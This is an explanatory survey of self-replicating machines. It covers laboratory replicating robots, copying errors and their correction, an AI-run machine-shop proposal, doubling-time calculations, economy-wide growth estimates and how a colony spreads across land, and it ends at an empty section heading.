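A space probe far from Earth could not rely on deliveries or workers. In 2020, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a small probe that would make about 70% of its own mass from local materials and carry the chips and other complex electronics for its copies. Each copy would then need a kit weighing 30% as much as a probe, so a probe with enough kits for ten copies would have to carry three times its own mass in parts. Once the probe and its copies had used all ten kits, there would be eleven probes,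 and none could make another.

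## Assembly, control and copying errors

Even with every part in stock, a replicator has to find each one, orient it, fit it and check the joint. It then has to test the finished copy and load its instructions. NASA's lunar factory would have about a million parts and a year to copy itself, which allows 32 seconds per part if it works continuously. If one part in a thousand were fitted wrongly, the factory would have to find and refit nearly three a day.

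Repairs add to the assembly work. If parts lasted ten years on average, about 270 of the million would fail each day, and replacing them would take a tenth as much work as building the copy. Finding a fault may take longer than fixing it. A motor that doesn't turn may have a broken wire, a jammed bearing or no command to turn, and without human mechanics the machine has to identify the cause itself.

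### Robots that copied themselves from finished units

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University began with a course, described by Freitas and Merkle, in which eight student teams designed robots, partly from LEGO kits, that were meant to copy themselves from a complete set of components. The students steered them by remote control to concentrate on the mechanics. Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) then removed the operator and, in *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, claimed the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot. It had four units: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper with sensors. The researchers supplied all four ready-made, so the robot only had to bring them together. In a later version by Lee and Chirikjian (2007), a robot assembled six units into a working replica in partly structured surroundings.

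*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots built from identical cubes at Cornell University. Each cube was 10 centimetres across, with two halves that swivelled against each other and electromagnets that held or released neighbouring cubes. Weiss reported in Science News that a four-cube robot copied itself by picking up new cubes and stacking them, bending into an L or an upside-down U on the way. One copy took about two and a half minutes, according to a caption from the paper quoted in pmokeefe's blog post *Robotics* (2005).

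People kept two feeding points stocked with cubes, and the robot drew power from contacts in the table (*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce*, 2005). Each cube came with a motor and a microprocessor, and The Engineer reports that the microprocessor already held the complete copying program. The robot therefore made none of its parts and did not have to pass on any instructions.

MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms designed robots made of the same small blocks as the structures they build. The blocks carry electricity and data as well as weight, and a robot is a string of them that moves like an inchworm. By 2022 the group had written software to decide when a robot should extend the structure, build another robot or build a bigger one. But the joints between the blocks were too weak for one robot to make another. Neil Gershenfeld, the centre's director, said in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler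 robots show potential for making larger structures* that the group was not quite at that point.

*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, 2024) describes a robot that assembled a second robot, with solder replacing the magnetic joints. The robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person feeds in each module, the robot stacks it, and small heaters melt the solder, which takes about six minutes per joint. When the first robot can no longer reach the top of the copy, the half-built copy moves to bring the next joint within reach. A central computer plans the movements.

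Smith and colleagues also walked a robot back and forth along a beam. Its failure rate was 7.1%, mainly because it could not detect a failed step. If that is the rate for each step, the robot has a 48% chance of taking ten steps without a failure.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes machines that grow by adding modules. Each module is a battery-powered bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. Three bars joined into a triangle and three others into a star. The triangle then attached itself to the star, and the combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another test, it dropped a "dead" bar and picked up a replacement.

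A person steered the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment. The team adjusted the surroundings over 37 attempts at folding, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. A finished tetrahedron could also lift a flat arrangement of bars into a second tetrahedron, which is the closest this system comes to replication. This worked in three of ten attempts with the final set-up.

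Wyder and colleagues' simulation gives little support to their argument that the bars could grow even if they moved at random. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, random movements often produced the flat shape but never a tetrahedron, so the chance of forming a tetrahedron in one run is probably below 0.15% and could be far lower.

All these robots started with motors, magnets and electronics from ordinary factories. A single bar contains more than $200 worth of materials, including neodymium magnets that would be hard for a machine fed on dirt to make. *Robotic Self-Replication* (Moses and Chirikjian, 2019) reviews the field and treats replication from raw materials as not yet achieved. The laboratory robots show that a machine can join a few large units into a working copy, but they do not test the mining, chemistry and manufacture that would come first.

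### Degree of self-replication

Lipson's team at Cornell, which built the cubes, suggested treating self-replication as a matter of degree, according to Foresight Institute's *self replicating robots and degrees of self replication*. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, gives a simple formula:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of an input part

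If the input parts differ widely, he recommends using the most complicated one. Complexity can mean the number of components, the work or energy needed to make something, or the length of the program that directs its manufacture.

Chirikjian puts the degree at perhaps millions for a bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, and at tens or hundreds for existing robots. Even the lower figure may be too high for some robots. If each of the four Cornell cubes has complexity C, the robot has complexity 4C and its degree is 4, however complex the cubes are. The degree would be higher if the robot assembled each cube from its components.

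Importing a complex chip sharply lowers a machine's degree under this formula. Suppose a factory makes a million simple parts from dirt and imports one chip with a million transistors. Counting each transistor as a part, the factory has two million parts and its most complicated input has one million, so its degree is 2. That is lower than the cube robot's, although the factory does far more of the work of copying itself. The degree is therefore best read alongside closure, which would be nearly 100% by mass for the factory and zero for the cubes.

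Chirikjian also notes that a more complex machine can work with simpler inputs but has more of itself to copy. He favours importing a few light, complicated parts because this eases the trade-off.

### Why tidy surroundings help

A robot that takes parts from a rack has an easier job than one that searches a heap. Engineers measure the difference with entropy, a measure of disorder. If a part can be in several positions, and position i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

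H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. For N equally likely positions this is simply log₂ N.

If a robot must locate a part lying flat on one square metre of floor to the nearest millimetre and its direction to the nearest degree, there are a million possible places and 360 possible directions. That makes 360 million possibilities, or about 28 bits of entropy. A part held in one known position in a rack has zero entropy. The robot can use a camera to find the part's position and direction, or whoever loads the rack can set them beforehand.

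Mechanical guides can remove some of the uncertainty about a part's position without a camera. Suppose a disc 10 centimetres across lies anywhere in a round tray 2 metres across, and a robot pushes it into a round tray 12 centimetres across. The area in which the disc's centre can lie shrinks by a factor of about 9,000, which removes 13 bits of uncertainty about its position.

Symmetrical parts also help. A cube fits a cubic hole in 24 orientations, and a ball fits a round socket in any orientation. A robot therefore needs very little skill to handle simple, symmetrical parts from a tidy rack, and people have done much of the difficult work before the demonstration starts.

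Freitas and Merkle describe an extreme case, a design by the company Zyvex for microscopic robot arms. One arm would build a second on a facing surface, the two would build two more, and so on. People would lay out every part in exactly the right place beforehand, and outside equipment would supply power and control signals. The number of arms could double quickly, but only until the parts ran out.

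A replicator could keep its own surroundings tidy. If a robot takes a casting straight from the mould to a numbered shelf, the casting's position never becomes uncertain. The tracks in Lackner and Wendt's desert colony would similarly restrict where the auxons could be. But the colony would have to copy the shelves and tracks too, and it would still have to deal with windblown dust and irregular ground.

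Entropy does not measure every difficulty in assembly. A million parts at 28 bits each come to 28 million bits, a trivial amount for a computer, but a tangled wire or a sticky joint may be hard to handle even when the robot knows exactly where it is.

### How defects build up

Suppose each copy works 1% less well than its parent and nothing corrects the loss. After n generations, performance falls to 0.99ⁿ of the original, which is 82% after 20 generations and 55% after 60. If an inspection system corrected nine-tenths of the loss, the decline would be much slower:

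| Uncorrected loss per generation | Performance after 20 generations | After 60 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

If the loss is in speed, each generation also takes longer than the last to make its successor. With an uncorrected loss of 1% per generation, 20 successive generations take as long as 22 at the original speed, and 60 take as long as 82.

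The average machine in a growing colony would perform better than the machines furthest in descent from the seed. If every machine makes one copy per cycle and none wears out, the average machine after 20 cycles is ten generations from the seed. Average performance is then 0.995²⁰, or 90%, and after 60 cycles it is 74%. These figures ignore the slowdown. A colony can limit the effect of copying errors if its oldest, most accurate machines make the most critical parts.

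Real defects are often less gradual. A shaft that comes out slightly thicker in each generation may fit for ten generations and jam in the eleventh. Checking only that parts work would give little warning of this, so the colony would also need to measure them.

The worst method is to copy each part from the parent's part. Aluminium shrinks by about 1.3% as it cools in a mould. If each generation used the previous generation's castings as patterns, a part 100 millimetres long would shrink to 77 millimetres after 20 generations. Foundries compensate by making the pattern slightly larger than the dimensions on the drawing. A replicator could do the same by working from stored dimensions and measuring the result.

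Chirikjian suggests using symmetry as another check. If a round part comes out with a flat spot, the machine can detect and remove the flaw without measuring the part against an original. This works well for random flaws, which affect different sides differently, but it would miss the shrinking casting, because a round part that shrinks evenly is still round.

Measuring instruments also come from earlier generations. A ruler copied from a slightly short ruler will make short parts measure as correct. The colony could import reference gauges, keep the original gauges to check copies against, or measure length by the wavelength of light, which does not change between generations but would add precise optical equipment to the parts list.

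The colony can also test each copy and scrap the bad ones for their materials. If it scraps one in ten, it grows by a factor of 1.9 per cycle instead of 2, and its doubling time lengthens by 8%. Scrapping therefore slows growth only slightly, as long as most copies are good and the tests catch the bad ones.

### Copying the instructions

In von Neumann's scheme, each machine copies a stored description for its offspring, which a computer can do almost perfectly. Freitas and Gilbreath's upper estimate for the description of a lunar factory was about a trillion bits. If the copier got one bit in a billion wrong, each new factory would start with about 1,000 errors in its description.

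Error-correcting codes use extra data to find and repair such mistakes. The simplest method stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, so a bit comes out wrong only if it is wrong in at least two copies. If errors are independent and have probability p, the chance of this is about 3p², or three in a billion billion. A trillion-bit description would then pick up one wrong bit in about 330,000 generations. More efficient codes need much less extra storage. Voting does not help if all three copies have the same mistake, so the designers would still have to get the original right.

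Suthakorn and Chirikjian explored an alternative in which the robot copies its control circuit by inspecting it, so the robot needs no separate description of the circuit. But a machine that copies this way may also copy faults, unless it has another way to recognise the correct design.

Chirikjian expects that compounded manufacturing errors would almost always make later generations work less well, whatever correction the designers used. He does not derive this, and good gauges might delay the decline for a very long time. He considers a limited lifespan acceptable. A seed that multiplied 10- to 100-fold before its descendants stopped copying would need only about three to seven doublings, and at 1% loss per generation the last generation would still work well.

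### The missing machinist

Control software has advanced more since 1980 than anything else a replicator needs. *Realization*, the chapter on building a replicator in NASA's 1980 study, warned that the software would be very complex and listed machine intelligence and computer vision among the subjects needing research. The 2005 cubes followed a fixed program. In 2018, Hein and Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* still called the role of AI in self-replication a neglected area. It argued that a controller trained in advance would perform poorly in surroundings that differed from its training data. Developers have since trained models on much broader collections of text, images and robot movements, so this objection is weaker now but still applies.

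A proposal from the mid-2020s relies on this progress. It starts from the observation that a machine shop can make nearly all its own parts if it has steel, electronics, a skilled machinist and enough time. If AI can replace the machinist, the shop can copy itself. The design is a 50-kilogram metal box, about a metre across, that contains robot arms and machine tools at one-fifth of normal size. People would feed it 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies for each copy.

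The AI, in a distant data centre, would read camera images and choose the next task, while ordinary software kept the task list, did the arithmetic and controlled the cutting tools. When the AI got stuck, it would ask a person, and every other box would receive the answer. Without this sharing, the staff would have to grow with the number of boxes.

The proposal estimates the replication time as follows:

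1. A machinist would need about a year to build a full-sized machine shop.
2. Tools one-fifth the size have one-fifth as far to move, so they finish in a fifth of the time.
3. A machine that never sleeps works about four times as many hours.
4. Clumsiness doubles the time.

The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The second step is the most doubtful, because inspection, heat treatment and recovery from mistakes may not speed up in smaller machines. If only half the work sped up, a copy would take nearly 16 weeks. The box would draw 3 kilowatts, so a five-week copy would use about 180 MJ per kilogram, not counting the energy to make the steel.

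Critics who work in manufacturing doubted that the machinist was the only thing missing. They objected that cutting tools wear out and that good ones contain uncommon metals. The proposed solution is to soften worn steel tools, recut them and harden them again. Critics also objected that each generation might be less precise than the last. Rough tools can make precise parts, such as bearing balls, but the box would have to repeat such methods in every generation.

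An engineer with experience of automated machining described a company that had tried for more than a decade to run its production without people. Its machines often worked unattended for six hours or more, but some needed frequent help. Machinists, for instance, replace worn cutting edges and clear tangled metal shavings, jobs that are easy for a person but hard to program.

Another objection is that the obstacle to building a self-copying shop was the machinist's wages. People could have controlled the robot arms remotely decades ago, so a shop with imported electronics may have been technically possible since then, but nobody built one because ordinary factories were cheaper. On this view, AI helps only if it costs less than the machinist and makes few expensive mistakes. The critic who raised this suggested testing the shop under remote control first, to show whether the mechanical design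 works before anyone has to trust the AI.

The proposal is most persuasive for a machine that receives steel and electronics. Steel and lubricant would make up about 98% of the box's supplies by weight, but the remaining 2% includes the chips. Feeding the box on rock would also require a steel mill, and replacing the machinist does not reduce the size of the mill. The proposal's guess is that a mill should melt at least a cubic metre of steel at a time, nearly 8 tonnes, which is enough for more than a hundred boxes.

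Factories have begun to test robots on some of the machinist's simpler tasks. Figure, an American robot maker, says its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures at a BMW plant in 2025, with a target of placing more than 99% correctly. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable with workers nearby, but a lunar factory that fitted a million parts a year would have about 27 faults a day to correct. Even Hyundai, which has its own car factories and controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that its humanoid robots would start sorting parts for its assembly lines only in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030.

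## How long the machines take to double

A factory that can copy itself in a year may not double every year, because the doubling time also depends on when new equipment starts work, how long it lasts, and how long materials wait between the mine and the finished machine.

### Growth in steps and continuous growth

Suppose a replicator takes a time τ to build one copy, and the copy starts building only when it is complete. The population then grows in steps. After n cycles, which take a total time t = nτ, one machine has become

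P = 2ⁿ = 2^(t/τ)

A factory can do better, because a half-built factory may already contain a working lathe. Freitas and Merkle divide the cycle into k equal periods and assume that everything finished in one period helps with the work in the next. With two periods, the original machine builds half a copy in the first. In the second, one and a half machines build another three-quarters, which makes 2.25 in all. Four periods give 2.44. With ever shorter periods the total, (1 + 1/k)^k, approaches e, or about 2.718. Growth is then continuous:

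P = e^(t/τ)

The doubling time falls from τ to 0.69τ. A delay before new machines start copying lengthens it. The table compares four cases, each starting from one working machine.

| When new equipment starts copying | Growth per cycle | Doubling time | Machines after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part at once | × 2.72 | 0.69τ | 485 million |
| Each copy when finished | × 2 | τ | 1.05 million |
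| One cycle after it is finished | × 1.62 | 1.44τ | about 18,000 |
| Two cycles after it is finished | × 1.47 | 1.81τ | about 2,700 |

A colony of auxons would grow almost continuously, because each new robot could start work long before the colony had doubled. A nanoreplicator would probably grow in steps, since a half-built one is unlikely to do anything useful.

Building several copies at once usually slows growth. If a machine takes twice as long to build two copies as to build one, the population triples in the time it would have quadrupled with one-at-a-time copying. By Freitas and Merkle's formula, building in pairs speeds growth only if a pair takes less than about 1.6 times as long as a single copy.

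### What wear and waiting do to the growth rate

When machines fail, Freitas and Merkle subtract the death rate from the birth rate:

r = b − m

Here b is the number of copies each machine makes per year and m is the share of machines that fail per year. If b is 1 and a fifth of the machines fail each year, r is 0.8, and the doubling time rises from about eight months to ten. If machines last only one year on average, b and m are equal and the population stops growing.

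Those figures assume that machines fail at random, new ones as often as old ones. Growth slows much less if machines wear out at a predictable age. If every machine in the same example stopped after exactly five years, r would fall only to 0.993, because a fast-growing population contains few old machines. In stepwise growth, the population still multiplies by 1.62 per cycle if each machine stops after two copies, and by 1.97 if each stops after five. Lackner and Wendt expected auxons to last several growth cycles, so old age would hardly slow the colony, though frequent breakdowns among new robots would slow it.

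Waiting has a different effect. Suppose the colony's output takes a time d to become working equipment, because someone or something must transport, install and test it. The equipment that starts work today then comes from the smaller colony that existed a time d ago, and the growth rate becomes

r = b × e^(−rd)

The rate appears on both sides, so one has to solve the equation by trial or by computer. With a delay of ten days, it gives:

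| Time to make one copy, without delay | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 253 days | 260 days |
| 10 days | 6.9 days | 12.2 days |
| 1 day | 17 hours | 4 days |
| 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 2 days |

A ten-day wait barely changes the doubling time of a machine that needs a year to copy itself. If the machine needs only a day, the same wait makes the doubling time almost six times as long, and making the machine ten times faster then only halves that time. A designer of fast replicators would therefore gain more from shortening the wait than from speeding up the tools.

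### The published times

The best-known figures range from a year to less than two minutes, but most of them are assumptions.

| Replicator | Time per copy or doubling | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year | Assumption | A design target, not derived from the speed of the machines |
| Auxons | 3–6 months | Claim for a proposed design | Lackner and Wendt's estimate for a colony without detailed designs |
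| Drexler's molecular machinery | about 1,000 seconds | Assumption | A billion atoms, placed at a million per second |
| Freitas's nanoreplicator | about 100 seconds | Assumption | A very fast hypothetical design |
| Bacteria | 15–20 minutes | Measurement | Fast-growing species in warm, rich broth |
| Algae and cyanobacteria | about 2 hours | Measurement | The fastest species in good light |

The two molecular figures, 100 and 1,000 seconds, do not suit a machine that feeds on rock and runs on sunlight. If building each kilogram takes 100 MJ, copying in 100 seconds requires a megawatt per kilogram of machinery. A good desert panel delivers about 200 watts per square metre at midday, so a solar-powered machine copying at that rate could weigh no more than 0.2 grams per square metre of collector. Copying in 1,000 seconds raises the limit to 2 grams, equivalent to a layer about two micrometres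 thick. The solar-powered specks that Freitas considered would need 3 to 15 hours of sunshine for each copy.

Bacteria grown in broth are a misleading standard for the machines' doubling time, because the broth supplies sugar and ready-made building blocks. Algae are a closer comparison because they grow from light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals, but they do not have to smelt metal or build anything rigid.

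A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, which means 20 years for NASA's factory and 5 to 10 for the auxons. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, it would take about five and a half hours. Freitas and Merkle give 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days, apparently because of a multiplication error. They thought the difference in speed would decide which replicators investors pay for, because someone who financed a large one might wait up to 20 years, pay skilled operators throughout, and end up with an obsolete factory.

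### Whether smaller machines copy faster

Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some built and some only proposed, and fitted the trend

τ = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with τ in seconds and M in kilograms. An organism 10,000 times heavier therefore takes about ten times as long. One explanation for the quarter power is that animals and plants distribute food and energy through branching networks, such as blood vessels, which take longer to supply a large body.

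There is no obvious reason why the quarter-power rule should apply to machines. Freitas and Merkle expect replication time to rise with the cube root of mass for machines of the same design, because smaller arms move shorter distances. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, which proposes a machine shop in a 50-kilogram box, relies on this cube-root rule. It reduces the mass of a 6,250-kilogram workshop by a factor of 125 and assumes a fivefold gain in speed. Under the quarter-power rule, the gain would be only 3.3-fold.

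Freitas and Merkle write that the large replicators proposed so far lie close to the biological trend. On a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, they do, but the differences are large in practice:

| Replicator | Mass | Proposed or measured time | Time from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
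| Auxon | about 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| Bacterium | about 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 15–20 minutes | 53 minutes |

The apparent agreement is also weak evidence because the times for the three machines are assumptions or estimates. The biological data also have problems. According to Freitas and Merkle, the time is gestation for mammals and birds, the age at first flowering for trees, and the interval between divisions for bacteria. An elephant's pregnancy lasts less than two years, but a female is usually at least ten years old when she has her first calf, so using gestation makes large mammals seem to replicate faster than they do.

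Copying time depends on more than mass. The cube robots at Cornell weighed far more than a bacterium but copied themselves in two and a half minutes, because people supplied finished cubes. By contrast, the molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match organisms of its size.

The choice of exponent also matters more when the machines differ greatly in size. A machine the size of a bacterium would be 10²⁰ times lighter than NASA's factory. Scaling down from a doubling time of one year gives about five minutes if doubling time varies with the quarter power of mass, and seven seconds if it varies with the cube root. The rules may help to compare two workshops of similar design, but they cannot predict how fast a nanoreplicator would double.

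### Treating an economy as one replicator

Industry as a whole already makes more factories, although it needs human workers to do so. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast industry could grow if robots and computers did all the work. His calculation has the advantage of starting from measurements of existing industries, using American data for 398 of them.

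The government's input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other to produce a dollar's worth of goods. A dollar of steel, for example, takes certain amounts of ore, coal and electricity. Binder adds the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and the rate at which they wear out. If people consume nothing and industry reinvests everything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry. The term Ax is the part used up as supplies, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at the rate g. The calculation finds the mix of industries for which g is largest. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the same John von Neumann who worked out the logic of self-copying machines.

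With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − a − d) / b. Suppose that for each dollar of yearly output, the industry uses 40 cents of its own product as supplies, spends 10 cents replacing equipment, and owns one dollar's worth of equipment. The remaining 50 cents can buy new equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles in 17 months.

The table below shows Binder's results for factories that run day and night except for necessary stops. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

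| Added assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Industry must pay for robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining costs double, and costlier power replaces fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months to start work | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

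A robot body costs $30,000 in this calculation. If robots cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, the growth rate in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. Labour is therefore a smaller obstacle than the stock of machinery, unless robots turn out to be very expensive.

Today's economy grows more slowly partly because of what it makes. Machinery is 1.1% of American output now but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from about 5% to nearly 20%. An economy starting from today's mix would have to build up those industries first. Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take roughly four years, and the second about half as long.

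Removing the offices and other equipment that exist only for human workers raises the maximum growth rate to about 1.15 per year, a doubling time of seven months, before accounting for any delays. If present-day solar panels supply all the energy, the maximum falls to 0.48 per year, a doubling time of 17 months, because the power industry needs 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as its own expansion requires. The corresponding time for machine tools is only about a month. Even if industry didn't have to build any equipment to supply its energy, the maximum would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because it would still have to build all its other equipment.

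Older production methods might allow faster doubling. Over the past 70 years, American factories have saved labour by using more machinery, and the growth rate that the tables allow has more than halved. If robots are cheap, it can make sense to return to a steel mill with many workers and little equipment. Binder combines methods from as far back as 1947 with lighter, shorter-lived equipment and better management, and arrives at a central estimate for the growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

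These figures apply to a replicator the size of a national economy, with trillions of dollars' worth of specialised plants. They are not evidence that a 100-tonne seed could double as quickly, especially on ordinary ground without concentrated ores.

### How factories and delays slow the solar film

The one-year plastic solar film described earlier could double in as little as 1.2 days if the energy needed to make it were the only limit. Binder then added the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in them.

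The energy used to build factories matters more in a fast-growing economy because the factories have had less time to produce goods. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and produces metal with an embodied energy of about 62 million MJ per year, so after 16 days the energy embodied in the metal exceeds the energy used to build the cell. Over ten years of use, building the cell would add almost nothing to the energy needed per tonne of metal. In an economy that doubles every week or two, the average cell is only a few weeks old, so building it accounts for a large share of that energy.

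If T₀ is the payback time without factories, the growth rate r satisfies

r × T₀ + r² × K = 1

K is the sum of each step's share of the payback time multiplied by the number of days its plant takes to process as much energy as went into building it. For the film used on site by day, T₀ is 1.7 days and K is 77 days squared. The equation gives r = 0.10 per day, a doubling time of 6.7 days.

| System | Energy payback time | Fastest doubling, film system only | With factories | With factories and delays |
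|---|---|---|---|---|
| On site, by day only | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, day and night | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, by day only | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, day and night | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The delays in the last column are short. Refining copper takes about a week, a solar panel laid at sunset produces nothing until morning, and a new plant has to warm up. The column leaves out transport. Even with 12 days of waiting at every link in the supply chain, Binder's limit stays within about a month.

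The result is a lower limit on the doubling time, because it counts only the energy system and the factories that build it. Binder says robots, vehicles and chips might well take longer to double, but are harder to analyse from basic physics. He also used an AI model to estimate how light a plant could be and still do each job for a year. Most come out between a sixth of the weight of today's equivalents and the same weight, but the delivery trucks have to do nearly 20 times as much work for their weight as today's trucks.

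A colony that feeds on dirt could not make this film, which needs iodine. The panel of glass, silicon and aluminium estimated earlier has a payback time of about 110 days. If the factories that make it take 15 to 45 days to use as much energy as it took to build them, roughly the average range for the film's factories, the same equation gives a doubling time of 12 to 14 weeks. This estimate includes no energy for tracks or assembly robots, so doubling in three months, the fastest rate claimed for the auxons, again looks unachievable.

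### Davidson and Hadshar's faster later stage

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar starting point with much simpler arithmetic. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (misprinted as billions in the paper). The two authors conclude that this capital could reproduce its own value in about two years. If growth were continuous, with new equipment put to work as soon as it was made, the doubling time would be 17 months. They expect capable AI managers to shorten it to a year or less.

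Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate is based on a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. That price assumes that existing factories spread their costs over many years. They lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years because a rapidly growing robot population would need new factories immediately, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace much of the paid labour. They call the whole analysis rough, and one appendix ends with the looser figure of "a few years".

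They then expect growth to speed up. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and they suppose that the robots' growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the population. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so the acceleration has to stop at some point.

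Davidson and Hadshar extend the trend to the number of robots that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power. The doubling time at that point ranges from a few days to less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. Less than a second is physically absurd for a robot, so they look to animals for a more sensible limit. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they settle on a doubling time of days or weeks.

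Animals are weak evidence for how quickly machines that feed on rock could double, because flies and rats eat food that plants have already made and don't have to build mines or furnaces for the next generation. They do support Davidson and Hadshar's narrower point that complicated bodies with brains can multiply quickly. Binder's figures for the solar film also give a doubling time of weeks, without relying on biology, but they depend on materials that a colony in ordinary ground would lack.

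### Objections to yearly doubling

Binder argues that doubling in a year is possible even though factories often take one to two years to build. He says that builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is only about half the construction time, and that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Even with delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, his growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, a doubling every 18 months. His argument is good for growth over years but much weaker for growth over weeks, where a few days' delay can matter more than the speed of the machines.

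The tables might also hide a slow industry inside a broader category. One reader of Binder's work thought this was most likely for advanced chips, because their factories are complex and take a long time to expand. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the equipment needed, and that industry could make up for the delay by building more chip plants earlier. But he had not studied chips in detail and conceded that he might be missing something. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge a similar gap, since their cost trends are for robots, and factories or infrastructure would limit the pace if they improved more slowly.

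Most economists expect far less growth. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu as one of those who think AI will add a few percentage points at most. Binder thinks these economists are in effect predicting that machines will not replace all human labour, which is a claim about technology more than economics. That may be right within Binder's model, which assumes full automation at the start, but because of that assumption the model cannot show that full automation will happen.

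Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and did not find them decisive. Epoch AI's researchers write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they now expect explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios than before. They also describe a problem with their own economic model, whose recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, around a fifth of the world's yearly output. Adding bottlenecks makes the results less extreme, but the modellers may then be choosing the answer they find believable.

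Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, and commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. For a desert or lunar colony, the likelihood depends first on whether anyone can build a working seed.

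## How a growing population spreads across land

A colony that runs on sunlight has to cover new ground at its edge to grow, because a second layer of panels would only shade the first. A short doubling time therefore leads to fast spread only if machines, materials or power can reach the edge quickly and be put to use there.

### Factories that run out of neighbours' ground

The limit appears almost at once if each factory can build only on the plot next to its own. Freitas and Merkle cite an analysis by Taneja and Walsh of identical square factories laid side by side. The number of factories can double for four generations. After that, the ones in the middle have neighbours on every side, and only those on the boundary can go on copying. In one layout, the number of factories after n cycles is

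P = 2n² − 6n + 8

This gives 16 factories after four cycles, the same as doubling. After ten cycles it gives 148 instead of 1,024, and after twenty, 688 instead of more than a million. Triangular factories can double for three generations and hexagonal ones for five.

One of NASA's 1980 designs laid out the whole factory field in advance so that each factory would have enough space and materials. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, each factory builds three copies at the same time, then stops copying and makes products. Three generations of copying bring the total to 40 factories.

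A colony can grow for much longer if the machines in the middle keep producing and send their output to the rim. The 120-metre lunar seed factory would work this way, and Freitas and Merkle write that it would expand with "an accelerating radius". It would stay circular to keep journeys inside it short, but a circle has the shortest edge for its area, so more freight would have to cross each metre of the edge.

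### How fast the edge has to move

Suppose a disc-shaped colony of radius R grows exponentially at the rate r. Its area is πR², so it adds r × πR² of new ground per year. That ground forms a thin ring around the edge, which is 2πR long. The edge therefore has to advance at a speed dR/dt that satisfies

2πR × dR/dt = r × πR²

which gives

dR/dt = rR/2

The edge has to move faster as the radius grows. If a lunar factory doubles every year, its edge has to move at only 21 metres a year at the start. After ten years the factory is nearly 4 kilometres across, and its edge has to move about 1.8 metres a day, which is still easy for a rover.

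If the edge can advance no faster than v, exponential growth ends when the radius reaches 2v/r. From then on the radius grows by the same distance every year, and the area grows roughly as the square of time. Each doubling of the area takes 0.41 × R/v, where R is the radius at the start of that doubling, so each one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

Even at its fastest, the edge of the population moves much more slowly than a vehicle. A truck can cross 1,000 kilometres of desert in a day or two, but the edge advances only after machines have levelled the ground, laid tracks or cables, and installed working equipment along the whole front.

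### Covering the Sahara

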